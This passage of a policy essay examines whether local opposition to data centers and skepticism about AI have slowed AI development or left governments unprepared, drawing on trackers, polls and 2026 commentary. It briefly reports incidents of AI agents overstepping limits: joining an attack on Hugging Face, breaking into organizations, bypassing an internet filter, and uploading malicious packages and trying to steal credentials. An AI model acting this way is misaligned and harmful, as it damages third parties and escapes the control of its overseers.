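The most frequently quoted figure comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, which also sells detailed versions of its reports. Its published totals combine projects that opponents blocked with those they only delayed. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives its total for the second quarter of 2026. Relae, another tracker, whose figures McLaren reports, counts only projects that stopped altogether, as does Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), which uses public records and financial information.

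| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Online Citizen, from Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | — | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Tom's Hardware, from Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| McLaren, from Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
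| Heatmap | 2026, to early October | Canceled | — | Over $260 billion |

The $130 billion counts a project that waits three months for a second hearing the same as one that will never be built, so it doesn't measure how much opponents stopped. Relae's 16 cancellations are more definite. Local governments formally denied seven and ruled out four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap's total averages nearly $90 billion a quarter, so the two counts of cancellations differ by a third or more. The gap is even wider over longer periods. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, presumably an error for $271 billion. That would be about what Heatmap counts for 2026 alone.

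The trend is also less clear than headlines suggest. Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first quarter and the second. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups jumped from 396 to 833 in the first quarter, but it was only 843 in the next report. Relae's count more than doubled from seven in the third quarter of 2025. But planned spending was growing by about 80% a year, and opponents can stop more projects when more are proposed. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told S&P Global that opposition would probably grow along with construction. Adjusted for the growth in planned spending, Relae's increase is closer to 25% than to 100%, and it is based on very few projects.

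Tom's Hardware puts the biggest companies' capital spending at $745 billion for 2026, or about $186 billion a quarter. Relae's figure for the loss, $64 billion, is about a third of that quarterly spending. But the comparison overstates the opponents' effect, because companies spend a project's budget over several years and developers propose many sites that they will never build. CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026), citing a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned American sites realistic.

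If the 16 stopped projects were typical, opponents removed about $22 billion of construction that would otherwise have happened, or 12% of a quarter's spending. Under the delay formula given earlier, with spending growing at 77% a year, a lasting 12% cut would delay AI by less than three months. This estimate is very rough. Opponents may well concentrate on the projects most likely to go ahead, which would make the loss larger, while any project a company rebuilds elsewhere makes it smaller.

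Meanwhile the industry kept growing. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) reports figures from the consultancy DatacenterHawk on colocation, the data center space that operators rent to other companies. Capacity that operators had built or leased in advance reached 77 gigawatts by the third quarter of 2026, compared with 51 gigawatts in all of 2025. North American customers leased a record 13.5 gigawatts in the same quarter that Relae counted its 16 stopped projects. Only 1.8% of capacity stood empty, down from 3.5% a year earlier, which favors the opponents because a company that loses a site has little spare space to move into.

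### Grid connections and borrowing costs

Public opposition is only one cause of data center delays. Clark and Halsey (2026) argue in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that the main bottleneck for large operators is connecting to the power grid. Big companies prefer expanding existing campuses to finding new sites, so local resistance mostly hurts smaller developers. Their survey of 2,247 registered voters, conducted for the California Institute of Technology in December 2025, found that more than 60% opposed a local data center, but Clark and Halsey think most of the industry can cope with this opposition.

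However, they do not estimate how many months of delay each obstacle causes, and they wrote in late February, before the record first quarter was over and before any state had imposed a moratorium. Their ranking is plausible but out of date in at least one respect. Texas had seen no cancellations when they wrote, but its governor has since made grid connection itself a political decision.

How much opposition delays a project also depends on whether the developer can seek power and permits at the same time. Suppose a project needs three years to get power and one year to get a permit. If the developer can pursue both at once, an extra year of hearings adds no delay, because the project would still be waiting for power. If the utility won't start work until the developer has the permit, the extra year delays the project by a full year. Both cases can look the same in a count of delayed projects,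 so the count can't show how much sooner AI companies would have had the computing power without the opposition.

Money is a third obstacle, and commercial skepticism adds to it. CNews reports that investors were selling the debt of companies tied to AI construction in October 2026, and that shares of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell almost 25% within a week. *Amerikas KI-Goldrausch verliert an Schwung* (Gerke, 2026), which draws on the same *Financial Times* report, adds an estimate by the research firm Gartner that companies like CoreWeave need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 to support their plans, while the AI developers they serve can earn at most $3.6 trillion. Developers short of money may withdraw projects that also face local protests, and the trackers' counts could include some of these withdrawals.

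### Whether building moves elsewhere

A common reply to opponents of data centers is that their victories only move the projects to more permissive places. Clark and Halsey describe many such places: some counties with falling property tax revenue want the projects, Goochland County in Virginia set up a special zone that avoids fights over approval, and the US Navy has invited companies to build on its bases.

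There is some evidence that data centers are moving, but little that ties the moves to opposition. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) lists Austin, Dallas–Fort Worth and West Texas among the five markets that took up the most capacity in the third quarter. But Texas was already growing fast, and opposition exceeded support there too in the Caltech survey. The clearest shift is in Europe, where the Nordic countries accounted for 49% of leasing in 2026, while the share of the five traditional markets, including London and Frankfurt, fell to 23%. Cheap power and a cool climate could explain that shift even if protests played no part.

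The argument looks weaker on a global scale. North America accounted for about three quarters of the capacity leased worldwide in the third quarter. The Middle East, often cited as a place American projects might go, accounted for just over 1%, or 232 megawatts. This could change, since the Middle East grew fastest in percentage terms and North America slowest.

Refusals can also spread. Superior acted because of a project next door, and Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month ban after developers approached its neighbors. If enough towns ban projects in advance, a blocked developer has fewer places to try. Measuring how much opposition slows construction would require tracking whether the developers of blocked projects built elsewhere, how much and how much later, which a count of cancellations doesn't show.

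Many of AI's harms don't depend on where data centers are built. Moving one from Wisconsin to Texas shifts the noise from one town to another. It doesn't stop a model from helping criminals write fraudulent messages, though it may delay the model by the months the move takes.

### Who ordered the pauses of 2026

The most direct slowdowns of 2026 happened inside the AI companies. After OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, the company paused some training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After finding that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its report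 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to incidents over the summer. On either account, OpenAI stopped because of what its systems had done, and did not need outside critics to argue that language models were overrated.

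The people who run AI companies expect AI to become very powerful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves. He called for outside evaluators inside the companies and for coordination on the speed of progress, and Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced. Someone convinced that the models were a dead end would have less reason to worry about what the next training run might lead to.

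This counts against the claim that skeptics are the ones restraining AI, but it does not make belief in AI a restraint overall, because the same belief led these companies to build the systems that they then had to pause. Doubt about AI can also justify a pause. Marcus has long called language models unreliable, and an unreliable agent with internet access is a good reason to stop a test, whether or not it will ever be superintelligent. Public hostility may also have made the companies more cautious, since 68% of Americans in the Annenberg poll said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the timing suggests that the incidents prompted the pauses.

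A pause in training also affects development more directly than blocking a data center. It stops work on an existing model, while a data center refused in 2026 might not have had working chips for at least another year.

### Slower development, slower use and less harm

The evidence that public opposition slows AI development is modest. Some construction didn't happen, and some weeks passed without training. Any slowdown has yet to show up in what the systems can do. ARC-AGI-3 scores leapt between March and September 2026, while local governments were rejecting data centers in record numbers. Most of those data centers would have opened after that period, so any effect on capabilities would also come later. The journalist Brian Merchant's case that critics are winning may therefore look stronger or weaker in 2028.

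The evidence does not show that public opposition slows the use of AI. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, though only 16% expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years. Use might have grown even faster if people liked AI better. Still, many Americans evidently use AI despite disliking it, so a poll showing hostility is a poor guide to whether people will use it at work or at home. Heavier users in the Caltech survey were also more willing to accept a local data center. If using AI makes people more tolerant of it, rising use could eventually weaken the opposition.

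The reduction in harm is easiest to show for people who live near a proposed data center. When a town refuses one, its residents avoid the noise and the demand on their water, but give up whatever jobs and tax revenue it would have brought. Some harms can also be reduced without building less. Tom's Hardware reports that after one data center raised residents' electricity bills by 76%, Virginia made the largest operators pay for the power lines that only they need. But avoiding the grid can cause other harm. Many companies now generate their own power on site, often by burning gas, and residents protest the pollution.

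The larger harms in this dispute, such as fraud, lost jobs and AI systems acting outside human control, come from what models do after training. The polls and the counts of canceled projects don't measure these harms. Even if Sheboygan keeps out every data center, its residents can still lose money to a scam or lose their jobs because of a model trained in Texas.

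## The argument that doubt leaves institutions unready, and the replies

People depend on legislatures, agencies, employers and unions to protect them from fraud, layoffs and other harms that AI can cause, and that protection works better if these institutions act before the harms begin. The main charge against skeptics is that they have persuaded these institutions to wait.

The argument has four steps. Experts say that AI is overrated or that its dangers are imaginary. The press and political parties repeat this. Officials come to expect a smaller or later change. They then put off hiring staff, spending money and passing laws, and the change arrives before they are ready. Even if all four happen, the officials might have waited anyway, in which case doubt is not to blame.

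| Step | What would show it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Experts doubt | Repeated surveys of researchers | A survey of 475 researchers from early 2025; many individual statements |
| Press and parties repeat the doubt | A count of coverage over time | Quotations from a few magazines, and examples of the opposite |
| Officials expect less | Interviews with officials about what they believe and why | Testimony, a tally of public statements, accounts of meetings |
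| Institutions put off preparing | A comparison of similar institutions whose leaders held different beliefs | No such comparison; scattered cases |

The comparison in the last row matters most. Suppose two states have similar budgets and similar problems, but only one governor thinks AI is a fad. If that governor's state hires fewer people to investigate AI fraud, doubt may be the reason. None of the essays in this dispute makes such a comparison.

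### Doubt as a delaying tactic

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute developed an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), when language models were still obscure. He distinguished doubt that aims at understanding a subject from "politicized" doubt, which has another aim, such as avoiding regulation. His model was the tobacco industry, which responded to the evidence on cancer from the 1950s onward by insisting that the science was unsettled. The tactic can work even if nobody believes that cigarettes are safe, as long as officials believe that the question is open and that they should wait until it is settled.

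Baum thought this could work even better for superintelligence. Nobody can test a system that does not exist, so uncertainty about its risks is hard to remove. Many of the experts best placed to judge the danger also work for the companies that would build superintelligence, and some of those companies run the websites where people get their news. In 2018, though, he found only hints of politicized doubt. Some academics played down superintelligence to protect their field from another collapse in funding, and a few technology executives who dismissed the danger had an obvious reason to dislike regulation. Of the 45 AGI projects he had surveyed, only two dismissed concerns about risk.

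Baum did not claim that the skeptics were wrong. His companion article for the World Economic Forum, *In order to prepare for the impact of AI*, calls them distinguished scholars and argues for preparing anyway. It compares AGI with asteroids, which Congress had NASA track although the chance of a collision was about 1 in 5,000 per century. Baum put the chance of an AGI catastrophe over the coming century as high as 1 in 100, or even 1 in 10. A skeptic who thinks the lower figure is ten times too high would still put the risk at 1 in 1,000, five times the asteroid risk. So moderate doubt should not stop an official from preparing if the official reasons as Congress did and if some measure is as useful against AGI as a telescope is against asteroids, though the second condition is much harder to meet.

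### From the university to the party

The essays of 2026 mostly drop Baum's suspicion about motives. They describe sincere doubters, most of them on the political left. The American socialist magazine *Jacobin* had already run a cover story on AI. Its author complained in a separate piece, *My cover story in Jacobin*, that the left was giving up its chance to shape the technology. In February 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans made this criticism in detail in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer.

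Kagan-Kans quoted four magazines, *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, that had described language models as word predictors or recyclers of old text with no real intelligence. He traced the idea to Emily Bender, who argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn what the words mean. He pointed out that this is a philosophical claim about meaning, which no improvement in performance could refute, but that people who repeat it tend to think they are describing what the software can do. A program might understand nothing, in Bender's sense, and still write working code. This distinction is the most useful part of his essay because it shows how readers could be misled even though Bender made no false prediction.

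Kagan-Kans also explained why academics might sound more doubtful than the field as a whole. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI program at Cambridge, told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately moved to companies, partly because the companies have the computers. People who trust universities and distrust companies therefore hear mainly from those who stayed. Kagan-Kans accepted that the same sorting has probably made the companies too optimistic.

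The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made the charge more harshly that June in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, calling the doubters deniers and including himself and his political allies among them. One of his examples was the doubt spread by a widely shared MIT study, which seemed to find that 95% of corporate AI pilots brought no measurable return. Relying on an analysis by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bregman wrote that the 95% included the 80% of companies that had never run a pilot. Of the remaining 20%, a quarter had succeeded within six months. That is still a poor result for an expensive product, but it is five times the success rate the headline implied. Bregman did not name an employer or agency that had dropped a plan because of the mistake.

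Four small magazines don't represent the whole press, however, and Kagan-Kans himself found *The New Yorker* and *The New York Times* more open-minded. Coverage seems to swing between too little attention and too much. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at breaking into computers, and Bregman complained that no major news site led with the model on the day it was announced. By September the complaint was the reverse. Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect described how the BBC's *Newsnight* then interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, and how the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." when he called a colleague of Coxon's "not unreasonable" for putting the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%.

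Even Kagan-Kans's examples changed over time. Seven months after he quoted *The Nation* comparing a chatbot's knowledge to a calculator's, the magazine published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

There is less evidence about political parties. Bregman reported that the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude. Kagan-Kans cited a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 44% of Republican consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. Doubt could explain both facts, but so could worries about confidentiality or dislike of the companies. Academics, too, may be hostile to AI for reasons other than doubt that it works. A historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's essay wrote that colleagues in the humanities mostly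 worry about students who get the shortcut before they have learned the skill.

### What officials believe

Some policymakers have shared the doubt. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy conversations often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies were seriously trying to build it. Doubt also reached Washington through a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank. It described AI as a further step in the decades-long spread of math and data through modern life, and argued that people still did the decisive work behind most of AI's celebrated feats.

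Officials were also hearing the other side. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, brought policymakers together in the US Capitol. According to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), they discussed possible warning signs of more autonomous systems and "no-regrets" steps, meaning steps the government would be glad to have taken even if AGI never came. By one tally, 40 sitting members of Congress, or about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of human control over AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The tally covers only public statements, so it misses members who worry in private and doesn't show whether the silent ones doubt AI or are busy with something else.

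The second possibility deserves more attention than the essays give it. An advocate who briefs European and international officials on catastrophic risks wrote in the summer of 2026 that most of the people who organize AI summits or work at the UN and the European Commission had never discussed such risks, and that some who had discussed them had dismissed them. After Mythos, ministers' aides took an interest in cyberattacks, but people still asked him whether it was just hype. His account is the closest thing to direct evidence for the third step, though he runs a think tank that gives such briefings and has an interest in showing they are needed.

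Even when officials dismiss powerful AI, skeptical academics may not be the reason. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House, reported after the 2026 summit in Delhi that many foreign officials found talk of AGI slightly disreputable because they heard it as an American imperial project. They distrusted the companies and the country behind the prediction, and may never have read Bender. Officials also spend little time with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023. Industry attended 84, civil society groups 12, and academics one.

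Politicians on the American left also seem less skeptical about AI than the writers in the magazines they read. Kagan-Kans conceded that the politicians were doing better than the intellectuals, citing Bernie Sanders and the later Biden administration. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, told Kagan-Kans that constituents came up to him worried about what AI can do, and that he did not hear them dismiss it.

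A larger difficulty for the argument is that the left's skeptics did not control the White House in 2026. The right did, and according to Kagan-Kans, nearly the whole American right agrees that AI is real. In September President Trump said that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). Skepticism in *n+1* is unlikely to have influenced that position. Doubt on the left could still have weakened the opposition's demands or slowed states and unions, so any search for its effects would have to look there.

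### From belief to law, staff and money

Kagan-Kans's central claim, about the fourth step, rests more on logic than on evidence. "If AI is fake," he wrote, "nothing needs to be done except dispel the myth". He added that some doubters don't even do that, because they expect the bubble to burst by itself. His example was an essay in *n+1* from the autumn of 2025 that predicted progress would stall. Weeks later, three companies released much stronger models.

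Doubt about AI's abilities weakens the case for some preparations but not others. Somebody who thinks AI cannot do skilled work has no reason to plan for mass unemployment, but still has good reason to test a tool before a hospital buys it, as Karpf argued using the example of ShotSpotter. Bender and Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* Kagan-Kans quotes, predict that AI will not take people's jobs but will make them much worse. Anyone who believed them would want rules on surveillance and workload but would see no need to change unemployment insurance.

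Brian Merchant, a technology journalist and historian of the Luddites, answered Kagan-Kans within about a week. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026), he argued that critics on the left were already getting results. Actors and screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to stop studios from using AI to undermine their jobs, and the public supported them. Bills to regulate AI in New York, Colorado and California had majority support, he wrote, and coalitions were blocking data centers. He gave left-wing criticism much of the credit, but acknowledged that AI executives had also contributed by announcing that they meant to automate everybody's work.

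Merchant's examples show that people who scorn AI companies can still prepare for what those companies do. He also treats the technology as real. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he says he has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, and describes bosses using it as leverage to deskill them.

But popular support for a bill doesn't mean that a staffed agency exists, and the measures Merchant lists address only some dangers. He cites California's No Robo Bosses Act. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office lists among his proposals a federal bill with almost the same name, which would bar employers from relying mainly on automated systems for decisions about workers. Such a law could help a driver whom an algorithm fires by email, but it wouldn't help a driver whose whole occupation disappears or stop an AI agent from breaking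 into another company's servers. Merchant and Kagan-Kans are to some extent talking past each other, since Merchant is counting protections against the AI that employers use now, while Kagan-Kans is looking for protections against what may come next.

Catherine Bracy is well placed to judge between them because her organization, TechEquity, leads more than 40 labor, civil rights and consumer groups that campaign for AI laws in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she praised Merchant's reply but mostly sided with the people he was replying to. She wrote that dismissing AI is common among progressives who work on AI policy, and that it hurts them politically because nobody can build a movement around a technology they have already called unimportant. She thinks the industry's bad behavior accounts for much of the left's gains.

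Her own coalition complicates the charge. Its agenda is based on the assumption that AI will have profound effects, and dozens of left-wing groups have signed up to it, even though she says many people in their movement think AI is a fancy autocomplete. The doubt did not stop them from working on laws, but she thinks it damaged their ability to explain those laws to the public. She also mentions a shortage of money, which would hold back campaigners whatever they believed.

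David Futrelle's September 2026 essay argues against people who deny that AI is dangerous, and it relies on incidents instead of forecasts. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four cases of its agents hacking other companies, and Meta disclosed one. Researchers said that OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a store of code that much of the software industry uses, and had tried to steal credentials there. OpenAI called the agents' actions benign. Futrelle noted that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were well coordinated and persistent, but not superhumanly intelligent. So a government could have foreseen the need for testing rules and a duty to report incidents without believing in superintelligence.

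Those incidents should have removed much of the doubt, so if doubt had been the main obstacle, preparation should have followed quickly. Some preparation did follow. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, which is scornful of predictions of doom, admits that the alarm had more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation and that states and cities were acting. It also reports that a bipartisan AI safety bill in Congress had stalled. This is weak evidence that something besides doubt was in the way, since a few weeks is a short time for a legislature.

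In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) argues that American agencies meant to protect the public no longer function, and that the press's obsession with doomsday hides this. If he is right, even an official fully convinced of AI's dangers would have no working agency to put in charge of dealing with them.

A small test case supports him up to a point. Companies sell made-to-order DNA, and biosecurity experts have long wanted them to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is cheap and is included in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but as of mid-2026 it still was not mandatory. The administration had endorsed screening in writing, so skeptics' claims that AI is fake can hardly be why it held back.

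Bregman's first recommendation, far more AI expertise inside government, would address Bode's problem as well as his own. He cites Britain's AI Security Institute as an example and likens it to the American drug regulator. That overstates the institute's power, since it tests models but can't keep one off the market. Still, staff who can run such tests are useful whether the next model is a breakthrough or a disappointment, so the case for hiring them doesn't depend on skeptics being wrong. Bregman also rejects a moratorium, partly because he expects data centers to move elsewhere.

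### How far the climate analogy holds

Both Kagan-Kans and Bregman compare AI skeptics to people who deny climate change. In Bregman's account, climate deniers said that the planet was not warming, then that people were not the cause, then that the effects would be mild. AI skeptics, he writes, said that the software only mimics, then that it cannot reason, then that no serious business uses it, then that the business is a bubble. But different people held those positions, so the list does not show that any one skeptic switched to a new objection when an earlier one failed. Kagan-Kans even criticizes Bender for hardly changing her position at all.

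The analogy also depends on what scientists had measured. Bregman compares the rising curve of carbon dioxide to a chart from METR, which estimates the length of coding tasks an AI can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In his summary, that length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. The trend is real and steep, and anybody who still judges AI by the chatbots of 2023 should look at it. But METR itself warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. More important, the physics connecting carbon dioxide to warming can be demonstrated in a simple laboratory experiment, as Baum pointed out, while no comparable law connects the length of a coding task to the number of people who lose their jobs.

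Climate change and AGI also differ in how much experts agree. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, so a layman who denies it rejects the judgment of nearly the whole field. AI researchers have no such consensus about AGI, and in the early 2025 survey the majority leaned toward the skeptics on one central question. Baum expected researchers to converge more slowly on superintelligence than on climate, because forecasts of superintelligence rest on the disputed concept of intelligence. Bregman replies that independent academics have been bringing their forecasts forward, which would be a reason to update one's beliefs but would not amount to a consensus.

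The analogy is weakest on who paid for the doubt. According to Baum, ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. AI companies, by contrast, tend to advertise the power of their products, and several of their leaders warn of catastrophe. The Contrarian and Doctorow think this attracts funding. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block free, open-source competitors. Baum foresaw something like this in 2018, when he compared corporate expressions of concern to greenwashing.

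None of these works shows AI companies paying anyone to say that AI is fake. If the companies do adopt a tobacco strategy, they are more likely to cast doubt on AI's dangers to avoid regulation than to cast doubt on its abilities, which would hurt sales. The industry's spending on friendly candidates is ordinary politics, which is different from manufacturing scientific doubt.

One part of the analogy still holds despite these objections. With both climate and AI, an official who demands proof of the worst case before acting may get that proof too late, even if the doubt is honest and nobody paid for it.

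### The complaint that governments already plan for AGI

Other critics believe policymakers take AGI too seriously. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that political attention in the United States, Britain and the European Union is focused on speculative future systems. It cites American measures aimed at models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, the British institute's focus on extreme risks, and the EU AI Act's provisions on systemic risks. If this is right, the third step of the argument against skeptics fails, because officials already expect a large change.

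Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, has made this complaint from his own experience of policy discussions. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), he wrote that people worried about existential risk had persuaded lawmakers and journalists far more effectively than skeptics had. At the meetings he attended, anyone who raised a doubt first apologized for sounding like a skeptic. The advocate whom ministers' aides asked about hype had almost the opposite experience. The two probably went to different meetings, and neither account shows how common either kind of meeting is.

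Salvaggio defends skeptics on the grounds that they tie policy to systems that exist. He thinks the greatest danger in talk of AGI is misplaced trust. Officials who hear that a technology is six to ten years from surpassing people may assume that today's version is good enough for limited use in places where it is not. A benefits office might then replace caseworkers with a chatbot that invents rules. On this account, belief in powerful AI leaves institutions unprepared. This is plausible, but he supports it with his experience of conferences and gives no example of an agency that made this mistake.

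He called AI fragile and "hopelessly stupid" in October 2025, and the incidents of the following summer make that description harder to accept as a guide to the danger. An unreliable system can still break into several companies, and that combination should worry a government more than unreliability or hacking ability alone.

Salvaggio's earlier essay, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), relies on the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's survey of 475 researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The essay's title claims more than this figure supports, because the question asked whether scaling would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect somebody to find a better method within two years. The answers also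 predate every model released in 2026. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, note that even some of the most publicly skeptical researchers do not rule out AGI within this decade.

The survey does support Salvaggio on priorities, since 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Like Read, he also objected to how loosely people use the term AGI. A government planning for AGI might be planning for several different things or have no specific technology in mind.

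*Noema*'s evidence shows that governments have written some provisions about future systems, but not that those provisions crowd out work on present harms. The essay acknowledges that the EU's law attempts to regulate present harms, and the systemic-risk rules are one section of that law. Britain set up its institute to study extreme risks, but the institute was also ready to test an immediate one. In April 2026, according to Bregman, it reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find and exploit critical weaknesses in real computer systems. One success does not justify every such body, but it counts against the idea that planning for speculative systems is wasted.

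Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a way to prepare that requires people to agree on less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy slowly, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adapt to new tools. They still urge governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover when something goes wrong. Like Marcus, they doubt that AI will transform society soon but recommend many measures anyway, contrary to Kagan-Kans's inference. Many of these measures overlap with what people who expect AGI want, much like the no-regrets steps discussed in the Capitol.

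The overlap does not include measures that take long to prepare and are useful only if the change is large. Bregman worries that if AI does much of Europe's work and the profits go to American companies, the taxes that fund pensions and health care will shrink. Rebuilding a tax system around that possibility would take years. Someone who expects AI to spread over decades has no reason to begin now, and will be far too late if the change takes five years.

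The writer Freddie deBoer replies that a truly big change will not need anyone to announce it, because people will notice and respond. The New York Times column *The left need sharper AI politics* grants him the point but warns that the change could come as a flood rather than a slowly rising sea. In the margin formula set out at the beginning, a government that starts preparing only once the change is visible has *S* equal to *T* and a margin of −*L*, so it is late by the whole time its preparation takes. Following deBoer's advice does little harm if the government needs six months to write rules for chatbots in schools, but makes it ten years late if it needs a treaty that takes ten years.

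## Whether people who expect powerful AI prepare for it

Critics who say AI skepticism leaves societies unprepared assume that people who expect powerful AI will prepare for it. Many people already expect it, so their behavior can be used to test this assumption. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Twenty percent thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 34% somewhat likely, a total of 53% after rounding. The margin of error was 3.1 points.

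There is little evidence that this majority did much about it. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, a 2026 post on the blog SmarterArticles, notes that about 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026 that its organizers called the largest ever held specifically about AI safety. The post adds that AI was not among the 16 national worries Gallup measured that March. Both facts are limited evidence, because a march in London shows little about Americans, and people could not pick a worry that Gallup left off its list.

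*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Americans did fill public hearings on data centers, but mostly over water and electricity bills.

In September 2026, eleven months after the poll, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models. President Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax.

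### How firmly people hold the belief

The 53% figure probably overstates how many people firmly expect disaster. Respondents seem to have had no "not sure" option, since the likely and unlikely answers add up to 100%. When asked in the same survey about AI's overall effect on humanity, 47% expected it to be mostly negative and 13% were unsure. So at least about 6% of the sample said AI would probably destroy humanity but did not call its effect mostly negative.

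The other answers are no more consistent. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, so at least 24% must have thought both likely. Some of them may have found each prediction plausible as they read it.

Other wordings produce lower numbers. When YouGov asked whether any technology would end the human race, 41% were concerned. In an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race. In a follow-up poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

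People who firmly believe the danger is real might still do nothing about it. The question set no date, so some of them may expect extinction in 300 years and have little reason to act this year. Even someone who expects it in ten years can't do much alone, since one vote or signature hardly changes the risk.

The people who build AI provide a more demanding test, because they know the subject and some have a great deal of money to spend on preparing. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. According to SmarterArticles, he added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, said that former colleagues were quietly making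 contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property.

Buying a farmhouse is preparation, though it protects one household at best. The larger problem is that Anthropic's researchers take the danger seriously and, by Hubinger's account, still don't know how to prevent it. Removing everyone's doubts wouldn't supply a plan, though it might lead more people to look for one. For this kind of danger, then, critics can at most accuse skeptics of reducing the number of people looking.

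### What happens when researchers change the message

Polls can't separate the effect of a belief from everything else about the people who hold it. Experiments do better because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people want more preparation for powerful AI when they read that it will arrive sooner. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no date.

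According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about job loss or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read forecasts, they found that reading one increased concern about unemployment but did not change which policies people wanted.

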